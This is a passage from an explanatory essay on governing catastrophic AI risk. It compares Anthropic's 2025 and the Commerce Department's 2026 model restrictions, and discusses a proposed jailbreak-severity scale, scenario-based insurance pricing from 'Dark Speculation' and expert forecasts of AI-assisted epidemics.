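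In early August, the administration reportedly finished a framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to see it. A developer outside the process therefore cannot know what test result would lead officials to block a model, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat every company alike.

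Anthropic's decision in 2025 and the department's in 2026 compare as follows:

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Commerce Department, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Help with biological and similar weapons | Use by foreign military intelligence |
| Threshold | Described in words before the decision | "Unacceptable risk", with no level given |
| Tests | Summary published at the release | None published with the order |
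| Stated probability | None | None |
| Effect on users | Some requests blocked | Both models withdrawn |
| Way to reverse it | Show that the model is below the threshold | No published criteria |

Anthropic's decision was easier to correct, mainly because the company said what would lead it to reverse the decision. The comparison is a little unfair to the department, which had to act on a flaw in a model that people were already using and could not safely publish instructions for exploiting that flaw. Anthropic had also kept details of possible weapons attacks secret in 2025. But officials could have shown secret evidence to Congress, and the four House members had offered to review it in a classified meeting.

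A common scale for jailbreaks could give "unacceptable" a clearer meaning. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the finding would score low on the first measure. That result is sensible, but it is also a reason for people outside Anthropic to help write the scale.

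### Pricing an imagined disaster

Neither Anthropic nor the department had a record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to produce such a probability. It also addresses Derbyshire's problem that nobody can list every outcome in advance, since analysts who rely on past experience will leave out the worst disasters.

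Their process has three steps, which people would repeat regularly:

1. A team of writers invents a catastrophe and describes in detail how it unfolds.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. Officials or company managers combine the estimates for many such stories into a few summary figures.

American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, a federal programme asked them to imagine a car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a light wind was blowing from the south-west. Each insurer had to estimate its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

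The insurers did not have to estimate how likely the bomb was. They could count the buildings and workers near the corner, but had no comparable way to count the terrorists who might attack it. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate the probability as well, which is harder and caused most of the trouble in the government's assessment of bioterrorism.

To combine the estimates, they start from a standard insurance formula in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

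total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the random number of events, and each Z is the damage from one event. In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the average number of events a year multiplied by the average damage per event. Suppose AI-assisted fraud causes 10 losses a year of $5 million each, or $50 million in all. A writer then imagines an AI-assisted attack on the power grid that would cost $20 billion. If underwriters expect one such attack every 200 years, it adds $100 million a year and triples the expected loss. If they expect one every 10,000 years, it adds only $2 million a year.

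The writers can therefore put any disaster on the list, but the underwriters can still give it almost no weight. This improves on both worst-case thinking and calculations that ignore anything unprecedented. It also resembles what Amoore criticised in event trees, where imagination becomes part of the calculation. Carpenter and colleagues want this, provided that different people do the imagining and the calculating. Someone who has spent weeks describing an attack in vivid detail is likely to overestimate its chances.

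Their mathematical model divides disasters into those that have happened, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Each round of scenario writing moves some disasters from the third group to the second. The process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than past events alone, under what they consider reasonable assumptions about the cost of producing and judging scenarios. This result describes an idealised process. Real underwriters may have no idea whether to expect a grid attack every 200 years or every 10,000, and the model cannot resolve that uncertainty. Nobody can tell how much danger remains among the disasters no one has thought of.

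Carpenter and colleagues also favour rich detail about causes and possible countermeasures. Detailed stories, such as Clarke's account of the Tenerife crash, give underwriters specific steps to question. But each added detail makes a story less probable, even if more convincing. A bomb on one corner in Atlanta is far less likely than a similar bomb somewhere in the United States, so underwriters would have to price all the attacks that the story represents.

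### Estimates of AI-assisted epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to put a number on one such family in July 2025. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, about the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The median specialist's estimates were:

| Situation | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Without the new AI ability | 0.3% |
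| AI matches a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Unlike a bare p(doom), these figures could support a decision, because they give the risk with and without specific measures. On the median estimates, the measures reduce the yearly chance by 1.1 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that means 1,100 fewer expected deaths a year, enough to justify wrongly blocking a great many questions about biology. But the benefit comes from the safeguards and the DNA screening together, so a company cannot credit all of it to its classifiers.

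The estimates are still judgements, and some evidence goes against them. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The models have improved greatly since then. Most of the specialists expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests indicated that a model had done so before the Institute published their answers.
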